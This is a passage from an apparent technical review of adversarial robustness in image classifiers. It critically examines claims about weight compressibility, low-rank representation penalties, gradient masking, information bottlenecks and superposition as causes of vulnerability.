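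High learning rates can make weights compressible without a penalty. When Barsbey and colleagues raised the learning rate, robustness to ℓ∞ attacks improved at first, but the gain disappeared once the rows became more compressible. The learning rate affects much else in training, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments with a penalty.

### One perturbation for many images

The first layer's weights determine which directions it stretches strongly, so these directions are the same for every image. An attacker might therefore fool a network on many images with one perturbation, called a universal adversarial perturbation.

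Ordinary networks already have this weakness. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built perturbations meant to work on any image. They built each one by going through 10,000 ImageNet photographs one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change a photograph's predicted label, they added the smallest change that would push that photograph over the decision boundary, then brought the total back within a size limit. With a limit of 10/255 per pixel, a single perturbation changed the predicted labels for 78% to 94% of new photographs, depending on which of six networks they attacked. A perturbation computed for VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five.

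Training on such perturbations helped only a little. After five more epochs, a freshly computed perturbation still changed 76% of one network's labels, down from 94%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found more than one sensitive direction. They computed five perturbations for a single network, all nearly perpendicular to one another.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) connected universal adversarial perturbations to singular directions in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*. They approximated the network up to a chosen layer by its Jacobian, then searched for the single perturbation that most changed that layer's representations of 64 images. A perturbation of size 10/255, built this way from an early layer of VGG-19, changed the predicted labels of 60% of 50,000 photographs.

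A layer's stretching factor was only a rough guide to how well the attack worked. Of the three networks that Khrulkov and Oseledets tested, the one with the smallest stretching factors was the hardest to fool. Within VGG-19, though, a later layer with a factor of 3,064 gave a fooling rate of 52%, while the early layer had a factor of only 785. A large change at one layer can evidently have little effect on the layers after it, and the alignment term in the theory of Barsbey and colleagues is meant to capture this.

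Barsbey and colleagues used universal perturbations, each applied unchanged to many images, to separate the effect of the weights' structure from that of their scale. In one set of fully connected networks, they increased row sparsity at a fixed Frobenius norm. In another, they fixed the norm at successively higher values without a sparsity penalty. Both changes made the networks easier to fool with perturbations computed for each image, but only row sparsity made them easier to fool with universal perturbations. A residual network gave the same result.

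This is good evidence that concentration has an effect that a larger scale does not. The effect of scale is harder to interpret. These fully connected networks had no bias terms, so scaling up all of a trained network's weights by the same factor doesn't change its decisions. Training at a larger norm must therefore have produced a different function, perhaps because each gradient step then changes the direction of the weights less.

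In the reverse experiment, residual networks trained on universal perturbations had a much lower spread among their dominant filters than networks trained on perturbations made for each image. Both kinds of training applied a one-step attack, which takes little compute, to a tenth of each batch.

### Pruning with less damage

Engineers make weights compressible so that they can prune them, so they need to know how robust the network is after pruning. Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained one residual network without a sparsity penalty and another with a strong one, then pruned more and more filters from every layer. The penalised network never matched the clean or robust accuracy that the other had before pruning. But as pruning continued, the unpenalised network lost both kinds of accuracy, while the penalised one kept considerably more of each. A network trained with a sparsity penalty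 can therefore be more robust after heavy pruning than one trained without it, even if it is less robust before pruning.

They propose two remedies. The first is to prune every layer to the same relative error η instead of by the same proportion. Each layer keeps as many filters as it needs to stay within that error, and the designer tries several values of η to find the one that comes closest to the desired overall sparsity. Layers with concentrated weights then lose more filters than the others. The second remedy is to penalise the variance among the norms of the largest 5% of filters in each layer during training. This evens out those norms without making the weights more compressible, much as the penalty of Schotthöfer and colleagues evens out the singular values of a low-rank core.

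On a residual network with a mild sparsity penalty, the remedies allowed much more pruning before clean and robust accuracy collapsed. However, the baseline was weak because it pruned every layer equally. In the benchmark by Piras and colleagues, plain magnitude pruning also kept far more robust accuracy at 99% sparsity when sparsity could vary between layers.

Barsbey and colleagues also tried penalising the alignment between the strong directions of neighbouring layers, so that a perturbation amplified by one layer would not enter the next layer along that next layer's most sensitive direction. This made compressible networks more robust too, but it currently takes too much computation to be practical.

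Retraining after pruning can itself reduce robustness. In one study, an adversarially trained network was pruned and then fine-tuned on clean images. As sparsity increased, its robust accuracy fell much faster than its clean accuracy. Fine-tuning on attacked images did not prevent this faster decline.

### When the weights also shrink

Barsbey and colleagues write that the weakness arises regardless of how a network becomes compressible. Their theorem supports only the narrower claim that concentration can raise sensitivity when the scale of the weights stays the same. Pruning often breaks this condition by reducing the scale.

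Deleting the weakest rows of a trained layer leaves its largest row sum unchanged, and deleting its smallest singular values leaves its spectral norm unchanged. In both cases the structure factor in the theorem grows while the Frobenius norm shrinks. The pruned layer keeps any sensitive directions it had, but pruning doesn't strengthen them. The result also doesn't cover stable rank normalisation, which fixes the spectral norm and lets the Frobenius norm fall.

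A penalty that both shrinks and concentrates weights has opposing effects on robustness, and Barsbey and colleagues measured the net effect for standard group lasso. This penalty takes about the same length off every row, so the short rows disappear and the long ones become shorter. In a residual network on CIFAR-10, very weak penalties raised robust accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount. With stronger penalties, the harm from concentration outweighed the benefit of smaller weights, and robust accuracy fell below that of the unpenalised network. Guo and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with magnitude pruning, but they removed scattered weights, to which the theorem applies differently.

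Scattered sparsity can offset some of the harm. Barsbey and colleagues found that penalising the sum of all absolute weights compensated for the effect of row sparsity under ℓ∞ attacks, as expected from the theorem's factor for sparse rows. The penalty did not help networks with concentrated singular values under ℓ2 attacks. If the benefit had come only from smaller weights, it would probably have appeared in both cases.

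Some structured pruning methods keep the norms low even though they weren't designed to. Barsbey and colleagues measured the largest row sums in residual networks pruned with HARP and with grouped kernel pruning, which removes two-dimensional slices of filters in a regular pattern. Both methods gave lower sums than simpler pruning methods did. The HARP comparison is uneven because HARP uses adversarial training and the simpler method used ordinary training. Grouped kernel pruning involves no adversarial training, so its lower norms must come from how it prunes.

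Low norms cannot fully explain robustness, since Liang and Huang found larger layer norms in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 than in an ordinary one. The compressibility results are most useful for comparing networks that share a design and training method but differ in how concentrated their weights are.

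## Whether the gains from constraining representations are real

In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues claim that lowering the dimension of a network's representations improves robustness much more than constraining its weights. During training, they approximate a layer's activations with a low-rank matrix and penalise the network for the approximation error. A ResNet-50 trained this way on clean CIFAR-10 images had 78.5% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/255. With spectral normalisation, the best of three weight constraints, accuracy was 43.8%.

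The first figure would be remarkable if it were right, because even the best adversarially trained networks reach only about 75% under AutoAttack. The claim holds only if the attacks were strong, the comparison with other methods was fair, and lower dimension caused the gain.

### The strength of the attacks

The ordinary ResNet-50 in the same experiment, trained without any penalty, kept 31.0% accuracy under attack, when it should have kept almost none. Ordinary networks score 0% under AutoAttack at this budget, and Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, reduced an ordinary 18-layer network to 0.0% with plain PGD at almost the same budget. The attack on the ResNet-50 therefore probably missed adversarial examples for nearly a third of the test images.

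PGD can overstate robustness even more than this. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with no regularisation. Some of them had higher accuracy under 20-step PGD than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for an adversarially trained network, but a stronger set of attacks reduced the accuracy of all of them to zero.

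The results for the penalised ResNet-50 give a clearer reason to doubt the gains. Sanyal and colleagues also ran a transfer attack on it, using images computed on the ordinary ResNet-50. An attacker with access to the penalised network's own gradients should do at least as well, but in the table the transfer attack does better. All figures are for 20 steps.

| Budget | Penalised, white-box | Penalised, transfer | Spectral normalisation, white-box | Ordinary, white-box |
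|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 43.8% | 31.0% |
| 10/255 | 78.1% | 47.5% | 36.4% | 21.8% |
| 16/255 | 77.0% | 28.0% | 22.6% | 7.8% |
| 20/255 | 76.6% | 20.6% | 18.1% | 4.5% |

At a perturbation budget of 20/255, accuracy was 76.6% under the white-box attack and 20.6% under the transfer attack. The white-box attack therefore failed to find adversarial examples that existed within the budget for at least 56% of the test images. White-box accuracy also barely falls as the budget grows. Athalye and colleagues list both patterns as warning signs of gradient masking.

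The transfer figures are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, so they should replace the white-box ones. The penalised network's lead over spectral normalisation then shrinks from 34.7 points to 13.0 at 8/255, and from 58.5 to 2.5 at 20/255. The lead at 8/255 may be smaller still, because AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack, and the images that survived PGD need not be the ones that survived the transfer attack. Depending on the overlap, between about 40% and 57% of the images survived both at 8/255, and the low end of that range is below the figure for spectral normalisation.

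Transfer attacks are also generally weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that even the best usually succeed less than half the time, so the true robust accuracy could be much lower than 56.8%. The figure for spectral normalisation is also only an upper bound, and there is no transfer test to check it. When Liang and Huang capped the singular values of ordinary networks, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to essentially zero at 8/255. The networks ranked in the experiment may therefore all have almost no robustness at this budget.

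Sanyal and colleagues ran the transfer attacks because they suspected that a low-rank structure might mask gradients. Their results support this suspicion, but they compared their method with the others using only white-box figures.

The attack's settings probably contributed. The appendix gives a step size of 1 without stating the scale. It cannot mean 1/255, because seven such steps would not reach a budget of 8/255, and the seven-step results would then be the same at every budget, but they differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, each step would push every pixel value to the edge of the budget, so the attack would never try the values in between. The appendix also reports that attacks with a fixed number of steps were "significantly weaker" than attacks that stopped at the first success, because further steps sometimes made a misclassified image correctly classified again.

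These faults should affect every network in the experiment, so they do not explain why the penalised ResNet-50 did so much better than the ordinary one. The penalty may have made the network so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss almost vanished. A transfer attack would avoid that problem because its gradients come from another network. Running AutoAttack would test this explanation.

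The anomaly, in which the transfer attack lowers accuracy more than the white-box attack, also appears on CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes grouped into 20. At 20/255, the penalised ResNet-50 had 29.8% accuracy under the white-box attack and 20.9% under the transfer attack. At 8/255, the white-box attack was stronger, and the penalty raised accuracy from 29.9% to 38.7%. With all 100 classes, the gain at 8/255 was only 1.8 points.

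The results for ResNet-18, the 18-layer version, are more believable. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ordinary network had 26.7% accuracy under the white-box attack. Penalising the last layer raised this to 31.3%, and penalising an earlier layer as well raised it to 37.6%. Both penalised networks had over 60% accuracy under the transfer attack, so the white-box attack was stronger, as it should be. On CIFAR-100 with 20 classes, the gains were only one or two percentage points.

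The anomaly appears even in ResNet-18 under DeepFool, an ℓ2 attack. Sanyal and colleagues measured the noise required to fool a network on 99% of the images, as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 norm. The figure was 1.6% for the ordinary network and apparently 18% for the network with two penalties. But noise of 5.5% was enough to fool the penalised network when the gradients came from the ordinary one. The improvement is therefore at most about 3.4-fold, rather than the elevenfold suggested by the first two figures.

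### The choice of competing methods

The three competing methods were stable rank normalisation, spectral normalisation, and SNIP, which prunes before training. Sanyal and colleagues ran each with the best settings from the paper that proposed it, but none of those settings was chosen for adversarial robustness. Stable rank normalisation was tuned for clean accuracy and image generation, and spectral normalisation was designed to stabilise the training of image generators. For SNIP, Sanyal and colleagues removed 70% of the weights, the most possible without lowering clean accuracy.

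Robustness can depend heavily on a method's settings, as Liang and Huang found when they varied the cap on singular values. A fair comparison would tune every method on attacked validation images and require all of them to have similar accuracy on clean images.

The comparison also does not compare reducing the dimension of weights with reducing the dimension of representations. Spectral normalisation changes neither the rank nor the stable rank of a matrix. SNIP makes matrices sparse, but a sparse matrix can have full rank, as Sanyal and colleagues point out with the example of the identity matrix. Only stable rank normalisation lowers anything like a dimension. Its accuracy at 8/255 was 37.6%, lower than spectral normalisation's, but at 20/255 it was slightly higher (18.4% against 18.1%).

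They compared these methods only on the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, where the anomaly is largest. Compared with the same ordinary network, spectral normalisation gained 12.8 points at 8/255 and stable rank normalisation gained 6.6. The more believable gains from the representation penalty, on ResNet-18, were 4.6 points with one penalised layer and 10.9 with two. Because the networks differ, these figures do not show that spectral normalisation is better, but they give no reason to think that constraining representations is much better either.

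### Whether lower dimension caused the gain

The most impressive result came from penalising the last layer, where even an ordinary network has an effective rank of only about ten on CIFAR-10. Sanyal and colleagues capped the rank of their matrix there at 100 and found that the exact limit hardly mattered. A cap of 100 does not by itself reduce the dimension of a representation that already has only about ten main directions.

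The penalty did remove almost all of the small variance outside the leading directions, and this had a real effect. On CIFAR-100 with 20 classes, a new linear classifier trained on only the five leading directions of the last layer reached 72% clean accuracy with the penalised network and 48% with the ordinary one. With all 2,048 dimensions, the figures were 78.1% and 75.6%. Removing this small variance could plausibly help against an attacker. However, the number of main directions would hardly change, so describing the effect simply as a reduction in dimension is misleading.

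The earlier layer penalised in ResNet-18 is a better test. It feeds 16,384 numbers into the last group of convolutions. With a penalty on the last layer only, the earlier layer's activations needed more than 1,000 directions to capture 99% of the variance. Penalising the earlier layer as well clearly lowered its dimension. Accuracy under the white-box attack at 8/255 rose from 31.3% to 37.6% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 25.4% to 24.4% on CIFAR-100. If lower dimension were the main cause of robustness, accuracy under attack should have risen on both datasets.

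The network with a linear bottleneck, which lowers dimension without the penalty, was no more robust than an ordinary one. The penalised networks tolerated about twice as much noise as the bottleneck network before being fooled half the time. Sanyal and colleagues also state that projecting the activations of a fully trained network onto fewer dimensions did not make it robust. Low dimension is therefore not sufficient for robustness, and how a method lowers it may matter more. The bottleneck is an imperfect control, though, because two layers with the same limit on rank can still differ in effective dimension.

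The method also contains a constraint that has nothing to do with dimension. A network could satisfy the low-rank penalty by making all its activations tiny, so a further term penalises

(1/n) · Σ | 1 − ‖aᵢ‖ |

where aᵢ is the representation of image i and n is the number of images. This pulls the length of every representation towards 1. An attack can then turn a representation but has less room to lengthen it. Fixing the length could also change the size of the logits, and so the reliability of PGD. A network trained with this term alone would show how much it contributes, but the experiments do not include one.

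Tests with random noise are the best evidence that the penalty does something useful, because they use no gradients and so gradient masking cannot affect them. When the experimenters added strong Gaussian noise to each pixel with a probability of 0.4, the penalty raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 57.7% to 75.1% and ResNet-50's from 69.7% to 75.1%. ResNet-50 therefore gained only 5.4 points, compared with 17.4 for ResNet-18. Yet against the white-box attack at 8/255, ResNet-50 appeared to gain about ten times as much as ResNet-18. Resistance to random noise is a poor guide to adversarial robustness, but this reversal is another reason to doubt ResNet-50's white-box result.

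The claim that dimension matters more than weights is therefore still unproven. A fair test would run AutoAttack and an adaptive attack on the same networks, with the competing methods properly tuned.

### Sparse, noisy and clustered activations

Rigorous retests of other defences that constrain activations show how misleading early results can be. Stochastic activation pruning, which is applied to an already trained network, randomly sets some activations to zero on each run and is more likely to keep the large ones. Athalye and colleagues concluded in 2018 that it added no robustness.

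That retest contained a mistake. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the reimplementation did not average the network's output over many runs, as the defence requires, and compensated with a setting that weakened the defence. When they implemented the defence correctly, the 2018 attack no longer worked. Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class succeeded less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps, but 70% of adversarial images computed on the unpruned network succeeded. A new attack then reduced accuracy to 0.1% at a budget of about 8/255.

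A transfer attack was again more successful than the white-box attack, and in this case almost none of the apparent robustness was real. The parallel with the low-rank penalty is not exact, because the penalised ResNet-50 had its own weights. The pruned and unpruned networks shared weights, which makes transfer unusually easy.

The k-winners-take-all activation keeps only the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Xiao and colleagues replaced ReLU with it, usually keeping a tenth or a fifth of the activations. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the output changes abruptly and, by design, its gradient is of little use to an attacker. With adversarial training, the method reached 50.7% robust accuracy in the original tests, compared with 43.6% for ReLU. An attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced the 50.7% to 0.16%.

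The combination was thus much less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues give a general reason for such failures. If the attack used during training cannot find adversarial examples, the network does not learn to resist them. A regulariser that masks gradients can therefore destroy robustness that adversarial training would otherwise have provided.

Some defences arrange representations by class. One, by Mustafa and others, gathers each class into a cluster and pushes the clusters apart, while another, by Pang and others, pulls each class towards a fixed centre. Croce and Hein tested both with AutoAttack, along with an adversarially trained ensemble that adds noise inside its layers. The table compares the original claims with the retests, all on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of about 8/255.

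| Constraint on activations | Original claim | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| k largest, ordinary training | 13.1% | 0% |
| k largest, adversarial training | 50.7% | 0.16% |
| Separate clusters for each class | 32.3% | 0.3% |
| Fixed centre for each class | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Noise in the layers, adversarial training | 51.5% | 45.6% |

For comparison, a network that Mądry and colleagues trained with adversarial training alone kept 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The noisy ensemble is the only entry in the table that matches that result.

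The network with fixed centres closely parallels the penalised ResNet-50. Its accuracy was 89.5% under the version of PGD in AutoAttack that maximises cross-entropy, but 0.00% under the version whose loss ignores the scale of the logits. A network can therefore score very highly under PGD without being robust at all.

Passing the usual checks does not prove that a gain is real either. Xiao and colleagues looked for the transfer anomaly and did not find it. Without adversarial training, their network kept 62.6% accuracy under a transfer attack and only 13.1% under the strongest white-box attack, but its true robust accuracy was zero. The absence of the anomaly is therefore not enough reason to accept the ResNet-18 results for the low-rank penalty. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about defences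 that inject noise, which can mask gradients without showing the five signs that Athalye and colleagues listed.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. The adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack reduced this to nearly zero. Most of AutoAttack's success against this network came from Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

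### Limiting information instead of dimension

An information bottleneck limits how much a representation reveals about the image. Training minimises

−I(Z, Y) + β · I(Z, X)

where X is the image, Y its label and Z the representation. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity tells about another, and β sets the strength of the constraint. Ideally, Z would keep what identifies the class and discard everything else, including details that an attacker could manipulate.

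Mutual information is hard to compute, so practical versions minimise an upper bound on this objective. The network produces a mean for each entry of the representation, then adds random noise. In the variational information bottleneck, the network also outputs the size of the noise, and the penalty grows as the distribution of Z for a given image departs from a fixed Gaussian. The conditional entropy bottleneck uses a separate Gaussian for each class and gives a tighter bound. Neither method needs a representation with few dimensions, and the bottleneck had 256 in the networks that Korshunova and colleagues trained on MNIST.

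Earlier work had reported that networks with a conditional entropy bottleneck could beat adversarially trained ones under PGD with no loss of clean accuracy. Korshunova and colleagues found signs of gradient masking both in these networks and in ones with a variational bottleneck. On MNIST, some networks with a variational bottleneck stayed above 10% accuracy under a one-step attack at a budget of 0.5, enough to turn every image grey. At a budget of 0.2, accuracy under 40-step PGD fell to zero with enough random restarts.

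On CIFAR-10, the best network with a conditional entropy bottleneck kept 15.8% accuracy at 8/255 under strong versions of PGD with several losses and many restarts. Its accuracy on clean images was over 90%. Results varied widely between networks that differed only in their random seed, and the reason is unclear. The best network's loss surface was unusually flat around one test image, so some of the 15.8% may still reflect a failure of the attack.

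A small real gain is still possible, since the networks without a bottleneck scored zero. Korshunova and colleagues consider their experiments inconclusive on this point. Even 15.8% is only about a third of what a basic adversarially trained network achieves.

They also built an artificial problem to show why a bottleneck may not select robust features. Each input has two numbers. The sign of the first always gives the correct class, and its size is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The second has the correct sign 90% of the time and never exceeds 1 in size. A perfect bottleneck needs only one bit, the sign of the first number. But the trained network also used the second number, so an attacker who could shift it by 1 did considerable damage. The exact objective favours the one-bit solution here, but training with an approximation did not find it.

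### Suppressing channels during adversarial training

Constraints on activations may be more useful as an addition to adversarial training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) observed that adversarial examples activate a layer's channels more strongly and more evenly than clean images do. Adversarial training largely removes the difference in strength, but attacked images still activate many channels that clean images of the same class rarely use.

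Bai and colleagues' method, CAS, adds a small classifier to an intermediate layer. The classifier learns a weight for how much each channel contributes to each class, and the network multiplies the channels by these weights before passing them on. During training, the network uses the weights for the correct class. That class is unknown at test time, so the network instead uses the weights for the class that the small classifier predicts. Bai and colleagues report that CAS consistently improves adversarial training.

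An attacker can also target the small classifier, because the network emphasises the wrong channels when this classifier predicts the wrong class. In *CIFS* (2021), which proposes a modified method of the same name, the attacker could choose how to divide the attack between this classifier and the final output. The table shows accuracy at the end of adversarial training for an 18-layer residual network, with the attacks at 8/255.

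| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 100-step PGD | SVHN, 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.6% | 44.7% | 45.8% |
| With CAS | 86.7% | 43.2% | 43.8% |
| With CIFS | 83.9% | 48.7% | 47.5% |

CAS raised clean accuracy by two points on CIFAR-10 but slightly lowered robust accuracy on both datasets.

CIFS sets the importance of each channel using the two highest-scoring classes instead of only the highest. In an attacked image, the correct class often has the second-highest score. A network with adversarial training alone gave the correct class the highest score in 46.6% of images under 20-step PGD and one of the two highest scores in 71.7%. Using both classes therefore makes the network more likely to keep the channels needed to recognise the correct class. Concentrating the activations in fewer channels also seemed to help. Switching off only the channels that counted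 against these two classes gave 49.9% accuracy under the same attack, while the version that concentrated activation most gave 51.2%.

Most of this gain, however, comes from preventing robust overfitting. Under the same attack, the network with adversarial training alone peaked at 50.6% around epoch 75, then fell to 46.6% by the end of training. The network with CIFS stayed close to its peak and finished at 51.2%. That is 4.6 points above the final result of adversarial training alone, but only about 0.6 points above its best checkpoint, which early stopping would have kept.

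## When low dimension helps and when it harms

Sanyal and colleagues expected networks with lower-dimensional representations to be harder to fool, but some later work points the other way. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that squeezing many classes into few dimensions creates adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because a dimension is too high. However, these papers do not all measure the dimension of the same thing. For CIFAR-10, four dimensions matter:

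- The input space has 3,072 dimensions, one per pixel value.
- The data vary in far fewer directions. Images of a single class have a participation ratio of about 10.
- A layer's representations have their own dimension. In the last layer of an ordinary network, Sanyal and colleagues found an effective rank of about ten.
- The accepted region of a class is the set of all inputs, including meaningless ones, that the network confidently assigns to that class. In an ordinary network, it has a participation ratio of about 3,060.

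A regulariser can lower one of these without lowering the others.

### Superposition and interference

A network may have to represent many features of an image, such as fur, wheels or a blue background. Researchers often assume that it represents each feature as a direction in a layer. If it represents more features than the layer has dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. Activating one feature then changes the values the network computes for others, which is called interference. Interference stays small on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can increase it by activating many together.

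Suppose the input consists of four numbers, each giving the evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network represents the classes in only two dimensions, as the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). It adds up these directions, weighted by the evidence, and scores each class by how far the sum points in that class's direction. The score of class 1 is then its evidence minus that of class 3, and the score of class 2 is its evidence minus that of class 4.

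| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.90 | −0.70 |
| Evidence after attack | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Score after attack | 0.78 | 0.82 | −0.78 | −0.82 |

The attacker changes each number by 0.06. Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network now predicts class 2. Half of the effect comes from classes 3 and 4, which should be irrelevant to the choice. With four dimensions, each score could equal the evidence for its class, and an attacker could change the prediction only by changing the correct answer as well.

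Overlap can be harmless. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane also overlap, but each class's score is 1.5 times its evidence minus half the total evidence. Subtracting the same amount from every class leaves their order unchanged. Similarly, ten classes fit into nine dimensions without creating any adversarial examples in this task.

### Toy networks

Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks on a task like this one, with sparse random inputs. Because the evidence determines the correct label, they could check whether an attack had changed that label or only the network's prediction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget they tried. With fewer dimensions than classes, robust accuracy fell steeply, as the table shows for a perturbation of size 0.2.

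| Bottleneck | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Each step to the right also adds classes, which makes the task harder. The extra difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because a network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while one with eight classes in two dimensions kept only 11.1%.

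In a linear network, the ℓ2 perturbation that does most to raise the score of class t relative to class s is proportional to

W₁ᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where W₁ holds the weights that map the input to the bottleneck, and w_t and w_s are the two classes' directions. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, since the formula holds for any linear network, with or without superposition. What superposition adds is that the formula then involves inputs that belong to other classes. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the other classes left its inputs alone.

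The number of dimensions does not determine the attack. Suppose two networks each represent three classes in two dimensions, with weight matrices of the same rank and the directions for classes 1 and 2 perpendicular. In one network, the direction for class 3 lies halfway between those for classes 1 and 2, and the best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the inputs of class 3. In the other, it lies halfway between the direction for class 1 and the opposite of the direction for class 2, and the best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes those inputs strongly.

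How networks arrange their classes also affects whether attacks transfer between them. With uncorrelated inputs, networks trained from different random seeds arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one worked on another. When correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested a different toy network, which compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. If each feature is rarely active, the network learns to represent more than 20 of them (superposition). Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity to vary the amount of superposition, and measured how much a small ℓ2 attack increased the reconstruction error. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension,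 except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Varying the sparsity also changes the test data, but they argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it.

They then trained the same networks adversarially, and the number of features per dimension fell. On average, features interfered with each other about twice as much in an ordinary network as in a robust one. The robust networks also resisted attacks better than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

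*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) offers an explanation based on the same toy model. Adversarially trained networks represent fewer features, and the ones they drop have more interference on average than the ones they keep. Most of the remaining features are in opposite pairs. If this also holds in larger networks, low dimension is harmful mainly when a network represents too many features in it.

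### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck of two to ten dimensions just before the final layer. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class's score, and correlated this with how much that class's direction overlapped with the direction from the original class to the wrong one. The correlation in the table leaves out the original and wrong classes, because an attack changes their scores by design. The last column gives accuracy under PGD at 2/255, from the paper's appendix.

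| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |

As the bottleneck narrows, the correlation rises from 0.16 to 0.89. The paper treats this as evidence that attacks exploit interference, but some of the rise follows from the low dimension itself. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, all ten scores depend on two numbers, so an attack that moves the representation towards one class largely determines how the other scores change.

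The correlation describes the form of successful attacks, not how often they succeed. Accuracy under PGD fell by only 2.3 points while the average overlap rose fivefold. Of the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, about 15% were still classified correctly under attack with ten dimensions and 20% with two. If superposition caused most of the vulnerability in these networks, that share should have been lower with two dimensions.

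Stevinson and colleagues interpret the flat robust accuracy differently. Accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions, such as blur and noise, fell from 77.2% to 50.2% along with clean accuracy, but robust accuracy did not fall with them. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability is not just a symptom of low capacity. They may be right, but the flat robust accuracy is also evidence against superposition as the main cause. However, robust accuracy was already low with the widest bottleneck, so a smaller perturbation budget would leave more room for a difference to appear.

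Their weight decay experiment has a similar limitation. In a transformer without an explicit bottleneck, they increased weight decay twentyfold and counted the directions needed to explain 95% of the variance in its 384-dimensional representations. This effective dimension fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between attack structure and overlap rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularisation may create adversarial vulnerability by reducing rank. But for this experiment they report the correlation, not robust accuracy, and in the bottleneck experiment the correlation rose just as far while robust accuracy barely fell.

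Liang and Huang found that strong weight decay made a ResNet-18 easier to fool. That result would fit the warning, but they did not measure the dimension of the representations, and weight decay has other effects on training.

Gorton and Lewis could not directly change superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it makes an image classifier robust. Instead, they tested whether making a classifier robust reduces superposition. They took 18-layer residual networks that others had trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks of different sizes, and fitted a sparse autoencoder to the representations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct each representation using a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With the same number of active directions, it reconstructed the representations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton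 and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation for the better reconstruction, but the representations of robust networks may vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however many features they contain. Standardising the activations before fitting the autoencoder, as Gorton and Lewis did, does not remove such a difference.

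They also found that attacked images activate more dictionary directions than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 directions on average, compared with 128 for images under a one-step attack and 351 under PGD. This is consistent with attacks working by activating many features at once, but the autoencoder had learned only from clean images and may represent unfamiliar inputs inefficiently.

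### The region a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues study the accepted region instead. They sample it by starting from random noise and following the gradient that raises the probability of the chosen class until it exceeds 90%. For an ordinary network, the results still look like noise and vary in almost every direction of the input space. On ImageNet, the accepted region of such a network has a participation ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for the natural images of a class.

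The participation ratio averages about 250 for the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, still far above that of natural images. It is lower for a few classes, and some of the samples become recognisable. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced images of horses, dogs and deer from regions with participation ratios between 80 and 140.

They use an ellipsoid to explain why a high-dimensional region should be easy to reach. Suppose the accepted region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre, in an input space of D dimensions where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

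(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

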